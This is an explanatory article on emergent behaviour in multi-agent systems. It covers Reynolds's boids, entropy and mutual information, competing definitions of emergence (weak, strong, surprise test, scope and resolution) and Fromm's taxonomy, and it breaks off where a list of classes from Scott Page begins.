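# Measuring Emergent Behaviour in Multi-Agent Systems: How It Is Identified, Classified, Measured and Managed

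## What is meant by emergent behaviour in a multi-agent system?

A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another. An agent may be a program, a robot or a simulated individual, as long as it chooses its own actions based on what it perceives. Engineers build these systems for warehouses, factories and drone fleets, while biologists and social scientists simulate them to study herds, crowds and markets. In many of the newest systems, a large language model, the kind of program used in chatbots, chooses each agent's actions.

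The behaviour of a multi-agent system is emergent, roughly, when the group does something that no member does alone and that nobody wrote into any of the members. Common examples are ant trails, traffic jams and flocks of birds. A European working group spent eighteen months trying to settle the vocabulary, but acknowledged in its report, *Self-organization in multi-agent systems* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2005), that emergence had no commonly accepted definition. Philosophers also distinguish weak emergence, which an observer can derive only by simulating the system, from strong emergence, which nobody could deduce from the parts even in principle.

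Nearly every definition of emergent behaviour relies on two levels of description. The micro level consists of the states and actions of individual agents, and the macro level consists of the properties of the group as a whole. A macro variable is any quantity computed from all the agents, such as the average heading of a flock.

### A flock with no flock in its rules

The standard illustration comes from computer animation. Craig Reynolds wanted to show a flock of birds on screen without drawing each bird's path by hand, so he programmed the single bird and let many copies interact. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, called these simulated birds "boids" and gave each of them three rules, in falling order of priority:

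1. Collision avoidance: avoid hitting nearby flockmates.
2. Velocity matching: try to match the heading and speed of nearby flockmates.
3. Flock centering: try to stay close to nearby flockmates.

"Nearby" means inside a sphere around the boid, and a neighbour's influence weakens with distance. Each rule produces a request to accelerate in some direction. The program grants these requests in order of priority until the boid reaches its acceleration limit, so the third rule can have no effect for a moment when a boid is about to hit something. Reynolds had first tried averaging the requests, which worked "pretty well" until two of them pointed in opposite directions and cancelled out. The boid then kept flying more or less straight and hit the obstacle.

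No line of a boid's program refers to the size, shape or direction of the flock, or to whether a flock exists, even though the rules use the words "flockmates" and "flock centering". A flockmate is any other boid within range, and the "center" in the third rule is only the centre of those neighbours. A boid deep inside the group has neighbours on all sides, so their centre is about where the boid already is and the third rule hardly moves it. At the edge, the neighbours are all on one side, so the same rule moves the boid inwards. This holds the flock together at its boundary, although the program contains no test for whether a boid is there.

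Boids released near one another soon head in roughly the same direction at roughly the same speed. Small flocks merge into larger ones, and a large flock can split to pass an obstacle. The model is deterministic apart from its random starting positions and settings, so the same start always produces the same flight, yet the flocks' behaviour still surprised Reynolds.

In an early version, he had every boid steer towards the centre of the entire flock, and the members of a scattered flock all rushed to the middle at once. He concluded that flocking "depends upon a limited, localized view of the world".

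Later writers usually call the three rules separation, alignment and cohesion. Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025), in *LLM-Powered Swarms*, used these names when they rebuilt the flock with OpenAI's GPT in place of ordinary code. At each time step, every boid sent the model three prompts, one per rule, and each reply was a small change to the boid's velocity. Thirty runs with three boids and five time steps took 1,350 prompts and about 1,054 seconds, against 3.5 seconds for the ordinary program. The ordinary flock also scored better on cohesion and separation, though the flocks were very small and the runs were short.

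I would be wary of the prompts more than of the running time.

 

Each prompt opens by telling the model that it is a boid, and the model's training text very probably included descriptions of boids. The flocking may therefore come from the model's training, even though the rules do not specify it. Reynolds's program does not raise this doubt, because its boids were not trained on any text.

### Emergence and self-organisation

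*Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) argues that emergence and self-organisation, which many writers treat as synonyms, are different things that happen to occur together. On its account, a system shows emergence when interactions at the micro level produce, over time, something coherent at the macro level that is new relative to the parts. "New" here means only that no single part contains a representation of the global behaviour. The behaviour is still implicit in the parts when they are studied in the setting where they interact.

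De Wolf and Holvoet define self-organisation as a process in which a system gains structure, and keeps it when conditions change, without outside control. The system may take in data from outside, but not instructions. Whether a system counts as self-organising therefore depends on where one draws its boundary. For example, Reynolds gave his boids an optional "migratory urge", a target that an animation script feeds to every boid to steer the flock. Without the urge, the boids go from random headings to a common one by themselves, and the flock is both self-organising and emergent. With the urge switched on, the common direction comes from the script, but the spacing between boids and the way the flock divides around a pillar still come from the three rules.

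Self-organisation can occur without emergence. De Wolf and Holvoet give the case of a team in which every agent holds a model of the global behaviour the team must achieve. For example, drones could each store the same diagram of a V and fly to a free place in it. They organise themselves, since order increases without outside commands, but the V is not emergent because every drone had it in memory from the start. The behaviour of a team with one controlling agent and a plan is not emergent for the same reason, even if the team can elect a new controller.

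Their example of emergence without self-organisation is a gas in a steady state. They say its volume is a property of the whole that results from attraction and repulsion between the particles, but the amount of structure stays the same over time, so nothing is organising itself. This is the weaker of the two cases. A gas in a closed box fills the box whether or not its particles attract and repel one another, and a property present from the outset does not fit well with their own requirement that emergents arise as the system evolves. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues think emergence without self-organisation is impossible, because the appearance of emergence implies that the system also self-organises.

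Drones following a stored diagram and drones following local rules could fly exactly the same paths. No calculation on the paths alone could then tell the two teams apart, so a rise in order is not enough to show emergence. Researchers have to look inside the agents, or interfere with them and watch what changes.

### Entropy and mutual information

Reynolds had no numerical measure of flocking. He admitted that the success of his simulations was hard to measure objectively, but noted that many viewers recognised a flock immediately. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues define a phenomenon as emergent only if some observer can recognise it as such. Many attempts to replace the observer's judgement with a calculation start from two quantities in information theory.

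Entropy is the average uncertainty of a variable. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½ each, which gives ½ + ½ = 1 bit, or one yes/no question's worth of uncertainty. A coin that lands heads three times in four has about 0.81 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has none. Two separate fair coins have four equally likely joint outcomes and a joint entropy, written H(X,Y), of 2 bits.

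Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, give the example of two magically linked coins. Each coin is fair, but the two match 80% of the time: both heads 40%, both tails 40%, and 10% for each mismatch. Their joint entropy is about 1.72 bits, compared with 2 bits if they were independent, and the difference of 0.28 bits is their mutual information. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, use the limiting case of the upper and hidden sides of a single coin. Each side has 1 bit of entropy, and the pair also has only 1 bit because each side determines the other.

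| Pair | H(X) | H(Y) | H(X,Y) | I(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent coins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two coins that match 80% of the time | 1 | 1 | 1.72 | 0.28 |
| Two sides of one coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To apply this to boids, we can sort each heading into north, east, south or west. In a scattered group where all four are equally common, the heading of a randomly chosen boid has 2 bits of entropy. Once every boid flies north, it has 0 bits, so the fall in entropy reflects the new order. Mutual information, however, can be zero even when alignment is perfect. If the flock flies north in every observation, two boids' headings share 0 bits because neither heading is uncertain. If the flock instead settles on each of the four directions equally often across runs, we can tell one boid's heading from the other's, and the two share 2 bits. Timme and Lapish warn more generally that the variables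 must vary across the observations. The analyst also chooses the number of compass sectors, which can change the result.

Shared information also does not prove interaction. If three fair coins always land the same way, any two of them share 1 bit, but they share nothing further once the third is known. The information that X and Y share once Z is known is called conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z). Similarly, if boids all followed a changing target set by a script, their headings would predict one another very well even with all three flocking rules switched off.

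The same formulas work for groups of variables. Two coins can be treated as one variable with four values, and two boids with four possible headings each as one variable with sixteen. An analyst can then calculate how much information the pair gives about a third boid, or about the flock's next turn, and compare it with the information each boid gives by itself.

### Four tasks

Research on emergent behaviour has several aims that are easy to confuse. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) group earlier work under four of them.

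| Task | Question | Asked of the boids |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Is there a group behaviour here that the agents do not show singly? | Have these boids formed a flock? |
| Classification | What kind of emergence is it? | Does the flock in turn constrain its members? |
| Measurement | How much of it is there? | How strongly do the headings depend on one another? |
| Management | How can designers encourage or prevent it? | Which change to the rules stops the flock from splitting? |

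The experiment by Chen and colleagues covers identification and measurement. They used reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train three simulated agents to push a box to a target together, and looked at whether a hierarchy would form among them. They calculated how much each agent's action would change if another agent's state changed slightly, then added up these dependencies to find whose state most affected the others. A hierarchy did form, and it shifted as the task moved from pushing the box straight to turning it. Depending on the starting settings of the agents' neural networks, either one agent dominated throughout or the dominant agent changed. The method measures influence within the team, which is narrower than emergence in general.

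The field can also be divided in other ways. In 2020 Kalantari, Nazemi and Masoumi published a systematic review of 180 papers on emergence in natural and artificial systems, and found studies of why and how to identify, measure, validate, predict, model, simulate and control it. Identification and measurement appear in both schemes, and control is close to management. Modelling and simulation are better understood as methods than as separate questions, since a researcher may simulate a flock to identify its behaviour, predict it or test a way of controlling it. The review reported a lack of work on many issues and called for new methods under all seven headings. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues had already written in 2005 that the measurement of self-organisation had received little attention.

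Chen and colleagues' comparison of earlier work gives some idea of where research has focused since. Of the 19 entries they list, 14 are marked for identification and 10 for measurement, but only 4 for classification and 3 for management. They chose these entries as background to their own experiment, so the counts do not cover the whole field. The labels are also inconsistent. For example, one project, on agents that cook together, is described in the text as addressing classification and measurement but marked in the table for identification and measurement.

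## Where do researchers disagree about what counts as emergence?

All four tasks depend on knowing which group behaviours are emergent, and researchers have not agreed on a test. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) introduces the problem with three pictures. The first shows the Ducky Derby, a yearly race in Chicago in which more than 75,000 rubber ducks drift along the river in what looks like a flock. The second shows about 400 drones forming the shape of a bird in a light show. The third shows a murmuration, a flock of starlings turning together in flight.

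They write that most people deny that the ducks are a swarm and agree that the starlings are one. Engineers tend to accept the drones as a swarm too, because their coordination succeeds, while biologists and psychologists reject them because of how that coordination came about. Researchers who define emergence are similarly divided between those who look at the result and those who look at the process behind it.

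### Derivable only by simulation

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) describes a system of small parts with a rule for how each part's state changes from one moment to the next, usually in response to nearby parts. He calls a property of the whole weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule, the starting state and any outside influences, "but only by simulation", by which he means applying the rule step by step to see the result.

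Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. Some patterns grow for ever under this rule. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, spreads live cells in all directions, and Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it keeps growing except to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

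Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002), compares this with a rule under which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell grows into a square that extends by one cell on every side at each step, so after n steps there are (2n + 1)² living cells. The square's growth is not weakly emergent because the formula gives the number of cells after 1,000 steps, 4,004,001, without a simulation.

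The same paper defines a property as nominally emergent if a whole can have it but its parts cannot. Any emergent property must meet at least this condition. For example, a set of points can form a circle, but a single point has no shape. Bedau calls this property "merely resultant" because anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can conclude at once that they form a circle. A weakly emergent property is nominally emergent but cannot be derived by such a shortcut.

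Bedau insists that the need to simulate does not come from human limits, because even an imaginary calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. It is hard to show that no short cut exists, and Bedau admits he has no proof of this for the R pentomino, a starting pattern in the Game of Life. He relies on empirical support instead. Patterns in the Game of Life can act as a universal computer, so no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilise. But this general result does not establish whether a short cut exists for any particular pattern.

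His definition is also very broad. He concedes that a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent relative to its molecules, and calls weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception". In the later paper he adds that weak emergence comes in degrees, since some properties have a short cut in principle that nobody could use in practice. A finding of weak emergence in a group of robots therefore means that the group's behaviour is hard to predict, but not that it is remarkable.

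### Why most work on agents sets strong emergence aside

Bedau takes his account of strong emergence from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor. A strongly emergent property depends on a system's parts but also acts on them directly, with a causal power that does not come from the parts' own powers. Bedau finds this logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic". He also thinks it has been useless to science. Its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, on embryonic cells and consciousness, most of which were about 25 years old when Bedau wrote.

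For simulated agents, there is a simpler reason to leave out strong emergence. When a program computes each agent's next action from its rules, the run itself derives the group's behaviour from the parts and their interactions, so that behaviour cannot be impossible to deduce from them. This argument does not cover robots in the physical world, but nobody has produced a case of strong emergence there. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) gives examples of the other types of emergence in multi-agent systems but omits the strong type because its authors know of no such system that shows it.

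Researchers do not always mean the same thing by strong emergence. Vega and Nowzari also describe it as irreducible, but their formal condition is that objects and group behaviours are created and destroyed over time, which is far easier to satisfy than irreducibility. In a simulation by Norman Packard, artificial creatures search for food, reproduce, mutate and die. Creatures appear and disappear throughout, yet Bedau classes the evolution of their mutation rates as weakly emergent, because running the program is enough to derive it.

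### Design, observation and surprise

In the late 1990s, researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software and robots, were using the word "emergence" freely. When a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, its programmer reaches for the debugger. When a society of agents does so, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), complained, researchers may simply record an emergent behaviour and move on. They proposed a test modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which replaces a definition with a human judge. It has three conditions:

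1. Design: a designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
2. Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the running system in a different language, L2.
3. Surprise: the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

Langton's ant, a single simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells, passes the test. On a black cell it paints the cell white and turns left, and on a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right. After thousands of moves it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely in one direction. Here L1 describes single moves and L2 describes patterns across thousands of cells, and knowing the moves would not lead an observer to expect the highway. Simulated wasps that place bricks according to a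 lookup table and build realistic nests also pass.

Luc Steels described a robot that follows walls by combining two behaviours, one that avoids obstacles and one that seeks walls. He called the wall-following emergent because the robot never senses or uses the category of equal distance from a wall. His reason is close to De Wolf and Holvoet's requirement that no part contain a representation of the global behaviour. Ronald and colleagues disagree with Steels because anyone who knows the two behaviours can easily work out that the robot will follow walls.

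They think Reynolds's simulated flock was a clear case of emergence in 1987 but may no longer qualify, because computer graphics has made such flocks familiar.

### What the observer sees and what the observer knows

Vega and Nowzari distinguish the states an outside observer can record from those the observer cannot. Each agent i has an observable state pᵢ, such as its position, and may have a hidden state zᵢ, such as its memory. P is the trajectories of all the agents together. Vega and Nowzari use "context" to mean P, the hidden states, and the rules and parameters of the system and its environment.

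The observer detects a group behaviour in three steps. First, the observer turns the trajectories into information, such as the average speed or the centre of the group. Next, the observer picks out the few quantities that matter for the behaviour, called its "information markers". Last, the observer checks whether the markers fall inside a set of values that defines the behaviour. The behaviour appears when the markers enter this set and disappears when they leave it.

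Their running example is a group of six agents, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and moving anticlockwise at speed 1. At time t, agent i is at

pᵢ(t) = (cos(iπ/3 + t), sin(iπ/3 + t)), for i = 1, …, 6

so each agent completes a lap every 2π seconds. Vega and Nowzari check the group for three behaviours.

| Behaviour | Markers | Values required | Values for the six agents | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
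| Milling | Average speed; "circliness", which is the gap between the largest and smallest distance from the centre, divided by the smallest | Speed above 0; circliness 0 | 1; 0 | Yes |
| Aggregation | 1 minus the agents' total body area divided by the area they enclose | 0 | Close to 1 for small agents | No |
| Diffusion | 1 − e^(s/d), where d is the mean distance to the nearest neighbour and s its standard deviation | 0 | 0 | Yes |

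For aggregation, the agents form the corners of a hexagon that encloses an area of about 2.60. If each agent were a disc of radius 0.05, the six discs would cover about 0.047, and the marker would be about 0.98. For diffusion, every agent's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, so s is 0 and the marker is 1 − e⁰ = 0. Milling and diffusion are therefore present together. In a second example, the agents start at random positions, and milling appears only after about 100 seconds.

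None of this shows why the agents are circling. Vega and Nowzari give four explanations that fit the same motion:

1. The agents are parts of one rigid object, like toy ducks on a merry-go-round. There is only one thing, so there is no emergence.
2. The agents are separate, but an outside force carries each of them round. An agent at (x, y) moves with velocity (−y, x), whatever the others do. This is nominal emergence.
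3. Each agent drives forward at constant speed, with a sensor that reports only whether another agent is in a cone in front of it. If one is, the agent turns as sharply as it can one way, and otherwise it turns the other way. Under the right conditions the group forms a circle. This is weak emergence.
4. Each agent has a controller designed to make the circle, which uses the agent's position relative to a central target and to its neighbours. This is also weak emergence.

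Vega and Nowzari use "nominal" and "weak" differently from Bedau. They call emergence nominal if each agent's motion depends only on its own state pᵢ, its own action uᵢ and time t, so that ṗᵢ = fᵢ(pᵢ, uᵢ, t), where the dot marks a rate of change. They call it weak if the motion also depends on the other agents, so that ṗᵢ = fᵢ(P, uᵢ, t). Two robots that pull on each other as if joined by a spring would show weak emergence under this definition but not under Bedau's, because a textbook formula gives their positions at any time.

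Vega and Nowzari also propose that any observable behaviour that arises through one type of emergence could, in another context, arise through the type below it. To go from weak to nominal emergence, for example, someone could record a murmuration and give each drone in a fleet one starling's path to follow.

### The ducks, the drones and the starlings

Bedau's definition applies to a property, so the answer for the ducks depends on which property one picks. No simulation is needed to predict that they all end up downstream, because the current carries every one of them. The exact outline of the raft they form depends on eddies and thousands of collisions, and probably nobody could predict it without a simulation. The drones' bird shape follows directly from the flight plan, much as a circle follows from the distances of its points. The starlings' changing shapes are probably weakly emergent,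 but there is no proof that simulation is the only way to predict them. Nothing known about the ducks, drones or starlings requires strong emergence.

The surprise test does not apply to the starlings, since nobody designed them. Ronald and Sipper (2001) state in *Surprise versus unsurprise* that they meant the test only for engineered systems. The ducks are manufactured, but nobody programmed interactions between them, so they do not meet the design condition either. The drones have a designer, but a viewer who has read the flight plan would not be surprised by the bird, and if the plan simply gives each drone its own path, it contains no local interactions.

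Vega and Nowzari call the ducks' emergence nominal and the starlings' weak. They do not classify the drones' emergence outright, but the drones' formation results from external instructions, which matches their description of nominal emergence. They separately set six conditions for a swarm, and only the starlings meet them all: several agents, similar agents, a recognisable group behaviour, agency, local interactions, and no leader or outside control.

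| Criterion | Ducks | Drones | Starlings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak emergence (Bedau) | Not the common drift; perhaps the raft's exact outline | No | Probably |
| Strong emergence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Surprise test (Ronald and colleagues) | Does not apply | Fails | Does not apply |
| Type of emergence (Vega and Nowzari) | Nominal | Nominal, by their description | Weak |
| Swarm (Vega and Nowzari) | No | No | Yes |

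Vega and Nowzari treat the duck race inconsistently. They classify its emergence as nominal because, they say, the race has no feedback of any kind. But in their checklist they mark the ducks as having local interactions, and their formula for local interactions is the one that defines weak emergence. The formula may well be the better guide, because floating ducks do push one another about. The ducks cannot sense anything and act on it, but the definition of weak emergence does not clearly require that.

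### If surprise fades, does emergence fade too?

Reynolds's flock can pass the surprise test in 1987 and fail it later, even if the program stays the same, because observers are no longer surprised. This makes no sense if emergence is a property of the flock. The complexity researcher Carlos Gershenson, whom Vega and Nowzari quote, objects that the surprise test would make emergence "a measure of our ignorance".

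Ronald and colleagues accept that a diagnosis of emergence depends on how sophisticated the observer is. As a partial defence, they argue that people are easily surprised, so the test should be how long the surprise lasts once the observer has thought hard about the design.

But flocks have mostly just lost their novelty. An animator who has watched a hundred simulated flocks knows from experience that the next one will part around a pillar. Bedau considers this kind of knowledge in a variant of the Game of Life where a cell is alive only if exactly two of its neighbours were alive at the previous step. Nearly every starting pattern spreads into a random "slime", and anyone who has run the program a few times can predict this. Bedau does not count such a prediction as a derivation, because it rests on experience of earlier runs, just as people know from experience that a rock can break a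 window. One still has to run the simulation to find out which slime a given pattern will produce. The objection therefore counts against using the feeling of surprise as a criterion for emergence, but much less against using the difficulty of deriving the behaviour from the rules.

Critics make a related complaint about Bedau's own definition, which they say is about knowledge, whatever he intends, because it depends on what one can derive. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes this objection to the philosopher Jessica Wilson, among others, and tries to avoid it by giving weak emergence a metaphysical reading. Bedau writes that if a new Newton found a short cut for some class of systems, this would change which properties people think are weakly emergent, but not which ones actually are. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), he answers that weak emergence is a distinctive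 kind of complex pattern in nature's network of causes, which exists whether or not anyone studies it. Even if he is right, researchers can be wrong about which properties are weakly emergent, and usually have no way to be certain.

Vega and Nowzari agree that a classification should not shift as people learn more. As a compromise, they propose defining it relative to a stated body of knowledge. The flock could then be surprising relative to what animators knew in 1987 and unsurprising relative to what they know now, without contradiction. This helps with reporting, but two laboratories could compare their classifications only if they used the same body of knowledge.

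In *Ten Questions about Emergence* (2005), Fromm thinks a definition of emergence probably doesn't need to include an observer, novelty or surprise. Fromm lists feedback loops and causal links between levels among the principles behind emergence. By contrast, Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues made an observer's recognition a necessary condition that same year.

### Do scope and resolution make a measure objective?

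If observers disagree because they look at a system differently, one remedy is to specify the scope and resolution of their descriptions. *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level* (Ryan, 2006) defines scope as the components and time span that a description covers, and resolution as the smallest difference it can capture. A macrostate has a wider scope than the corresponding microstate, a coarser resolution, or both. The paper counts a property as emergent if it is present in the macrostate but absent from the microstate.

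Ryan holds that a change of resolution alone never produces anything new. If a blurred photograph of a crowd shows a spiral, the sharp photograph contains the same spiral, because anyone can blur it and see the spiral. Ryan therefore regards weak emergent properties of this kind as limitations of the observer, who failed to see what was already there. This does not quite contradict Bedau, who is concerned with how much work it takes to extract the information rather than with Ryan's question of whether it is there.

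A wider scope can reveal a property that the parts lack. A Möbius strip, the loop made by giving a band a half twist and joining its ends, has only one side. Cutting a piece out of the loop leaves an ordinary strip with two sides, so only the whole loop has the property.

This definition suits measurement because two people who use the same scope, resolution and procedure for detecting a property will get the same answer. *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition* (2024) adopts it when detecting emergence from the trajectories of swarms, where flocking agents move in fewer independent ways than uncoordinated ones.

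Vega and Nowzari object that scope and resolution are not enough, and their example of circling agents supports this. With both fixed, agents in a current, agents with simple sensors and agents with a circle-making controller all follow the same paths. No calculation on those paths can tell them apart, just as none can tell drones that store a diagram from drones that follow local rules. Ryan's definition also seems to count the drones' bird as emergent, since the image is present in the fleet but in no single drone. Distinguishing a flight plan from a murmuration therefore requires a different tool. Vega and Nowzari also point out that resolution is hard to fix in practice because it is unclear how to measure it.

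Vega and Nowzari go too far, however, when they conclude that emergence is "ultimately subjective". Whether an agent has a sensor doesn't depend on whether an observer knows about it. Their own definitions of nominal and weak emergence refer to the equations that govern the agents' motion, which are the same for every observer. An observer who is unsure how the agents work can reduce that uncertainty by disturbing them. Vega and Nowzari note that groups which look alike under controlled conditions can behave very differently when perturbed. If one agent is pushed off the circle, the others will carry on as before if they are merely riding a current, but may change course if they react to one another.

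### Can designed or trained behaviour be emergent?

Reynolds wrote his three rules to produce a flock. If intended results didn't count as emergent, that would exclude the standard example of emergence and most of swarm robotics. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues suggest that engineers should try to produce and use emergent phenomena deliberately instead of eliminating them. It is hard to work backwards from a desired group behaviour to rules for the individuals. Fromm traced that problem to a 1994 paper by the computer scientist Pattie Maes and found it still open more than ten years later.

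A more useful distinction is whether the group behaviour is written down in advance. The bird shape that the drones form is set out in their flight plan before takeoff, whereas no boid's program describes a flock. The circle-making controllers fall in between. Vega and Nowzari count the circle as weakly emergent because the agents respond to one another, but they say the group is not a swarm, because the agents know what to do to create the circle. Their checklist marks the group as failing the condition about leaders and outside control, which is odd because no agent leads the group.

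Under Bedau's definition, a behaviour can be weakly emergent even if its designer intended it, but perhaps not if the designer can prove that it will occur. If engineers can prove that their controller always brings the agents into a circle, they can predict the circle without simulating the system, so it is resultant rather than weakly emergent. The better the theory behind a design, the less weak emergence remains. Ronald and Sipper similarly argue that conventional engineering aims to avoid surprise. A mail cart that follows a painted line, for example, should never surprise its engineer.

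Training makes it harder to decide what counts as emergence, because the designer no longer writes the rules. Ronald and Sipper consider robots trained by an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies their control programs and keeps those that score best. The designer usually defines the score in L2, the language of overall behaviour, and the algorithm finds settings in L1 that achieve it. Ronald and Sipper imagine an engineer who evolves a cleaning robot that picks up 72% of the rubbish on an office floor. The engineer asked for this result and tested for it, but cannot fully explain how the sensors and motors produce it. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" and count the behaviour as emergent.

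The rewarded result itself seems a poor candidate for emergence, since the designer specified it, even if only in the score. The means the agents find to achieve it are a better candidate. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents' task was to move a box, and they developed a hierarchy in the process. Rewarding agents also does not guarantee that they interact. Agents trained to fly in formation might each learn a fixed route, and the formation would then be only nominally emergent in Vega and Nowzari's terms. Bedau's definition is of little help here, because we can rarely work out what trained neural networks will do without running them, so nearly anything a group of them does might qualify.

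With language-model agents, the designer can also specify behaviour in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the study of emergent behaviour for open-ended settings in which the agents have no assigned roles. This excludes a team that divides its work because someone named one agent the manager and another the tester, but not habits that every agent brought from its training. A stricter rule would count only coordination among agents with purely local incentives and no reward for the group's success. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) instead uses a statistical test for synergy, which is information about the group's future that the agents carry only jointly. Researchers can apply such a test to designed, prompted and trained groups, but it does not show whether design, prompting or training produced the result.

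## How have emergent behaviours been classified?

Most definitions count both flocks and stock-market bubbles as emergent, but the two differ in obvious ways, and several researchers have tried to classify such behaviours. Some classify them by how the group influences its own members, and others by how predictable the behaviour is, what mechanism produces it, or whether the designer wanted it.

### Feedback between the group and its members

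Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* (2005) proposed a taxonomy that several later studies of multi-agent systems adopted. Its four types differ mainly in their feedback, the way an effect influences its own cause. Positive feedback amplifies a change and negative feedback damps it. Feedback is "top-down" if the group as a whole influences its members, and "peer-to-peer" if the members only influence one another.

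| Type | Feedback | Example | Roles of the parts | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia: simple, intentional | None | A clock | Fixed | Yes |
| Ib: simple, unintentional | Peer-to-peer | An avalanche | Fixed | Yes |
| IIa: weak, stable | Top-down, negative | Ants' foraging trails | Flexible | In principle |
| IIb: weak, unstable | Top-down, positive | A fad | Flexible | In principle |
| IIIa: multiple | Top-down, positive and negative | A leopard's spots | Fluctuating | No, or chaotic |
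| IIIb: adaptive | Many loops in an evolving system | New ecological niches after a mass extinction | Fluctuating | No, or chaotic |
| IV: strong | All of these, plus feedback between systems | The origin of life | A new world of roles | Not even in principle |

Type Ia covers machines and ordinary software, where the designer gives each part a fixed job. Fromm adds that each part behaves independently of the others' states, but this can't be true of a clock, where a gear turns only when its neighbour does. Type Ib includes quantities such as the slope of a sand pile, which no single grain can have. An average salary does not qualify, because each person already has a salary. Type Ib also includes chain reactions, in which one particle sets off the next, although Fromm introduces Type I as having no feedback.

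Ants following scent trails are an example of Type IIa. They wander off in different directions, but the trails they have laid draw them back to shared routes. Market prices work similarly, since high demand raises the price, which in turn reduces demand. In a fad, by contrast, people buy something because others are buying it, so each purchase leads to more.

One of Fromm's examples of Type IIIa is a grid game that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. Every player either always cooperates with its neighbours or always cheats them. After each round, the highest scorer among a square's occupant and its neighbours takes over that square. Cooperators support one another, so their clusters grow, but a large cluster gives cheats more cooperators to exploit. The result is a network of cheats surrounded by cooperators.

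Fromm's case for Type IV rests on a figure of about 10¹²⁰ bits, which is one estimate of how much information all the matter in the universe could have processed so far. A protein of n amino acids, drawn from 20 kinds, has 20ⁿ possible sequences, which exceeds 10¹²⁰ when n reaches 93. Fromm concludes that the laws of physics cannot determine what happens at the level of living things. This doesn't follow, because we can derive what one particular system does without checking every possibility. A computer memory of 400 bits also has more than 10¹²⁰ possible states, yet anyone can work out what a program will do with it by running the program.

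In practice, it can be hard to tell top-down feedback from peer-to-peer feedback. Fromm puts flocks in Type IIa because the flock influences the motion of each bird. But in Reynolds's boids, the flock's influence is just the combined influence of nearby boids, which sounds like the peer-to-peer feedback of Type Ib.

The class can also depend on how long one observes the system. Fromm lists stock-market bubbles under Type IIb, then puts real stock markets in Type IIIa. During the rise, buyers attract more buyers, which is positive feedback. Later, the high price deters buyers, which adds the negative feedback that Type IIIa requires.

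Even so, the taxonomy helps designers find the loop they would have to change. A swarm that overreacts needs more damping, whatever its type.

### Drones over a plume

Chen and colleagues describe a framework for drone swarms that Shweta Singh and three colleagues published in 2017. Singh's team simulated the individual drones, looked at how their local interactions led to group behaviour, and classified that behaviour using Fromm's taxonomy.

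Singh (2017), in *Detection of Emergent Behaviors in System of Dynamical Systems Using Similitude Theory*, simulated drones that had to cover a plume while keeping down "information age", roughly how out of date their picture of the area was. The drones either managed this or flocked. When they flocked, the information age rose, presumably because drones that bunch together leave the rest of the plume unwatched. Singh combined the system's variables into ratios without units, which leaves fewer quantities to monitor. Certain values of these ratios mark the boundary between kinds of behaviour, so a program can calculate how close the swarm is to flocking.

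Singh does not assign the flocking to one of Fromm's types in this paper, and lists a complete taxonomy of emergence among the open questions. But Boukehila, in *Fuzzy Logic for Emergence Verification* (2022), gives a formal rule for Type II that extends the one from the drone framework:

TypeII ≡ EmergentBehavior ⊓ ∃hasParticipant.(System ⊓ sendNegativeFeedbackTo.Component)

A behaviour is Type II if it is emergent and involves a system that sends negative feedback to one of its components. The drones' flocking would satisfy this rule if the flock tends to pull back drones that stray. A fad would not, because its feedback is positive, but Fromm also classifies fads as Type II.

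Boukehila applied the rule to boids. A program counted how often each bird acted on separation, alignment and cohesion, and a classifier used these counts to determine whether weak emergence had occurred. The classifier was correct in 80.3% to 91.3% of cases, depending on the settings. These results are little evidence of whether the taxonomy is reliable, because Boukehila assumes from the start that boids always show emergence.

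Boukehila also uses Fromm's terms in a different sense. He calls the separation rule positive feedback if the expert does not want the birds to flock. For Fromm, the sign depends only on whether the loop amplifies or damps a change. Two people citing Fromm could therefore give the same rule's feedback opposite signs.

### How far anyone could have predicted it

Systems engineers often care more about whether a behaviour will catch them out. Adcock, Jackson and colleagues, in *Emergence*, an article in an online handbook of systems engineering, describe three classes from the complexity researcher Scott Page:

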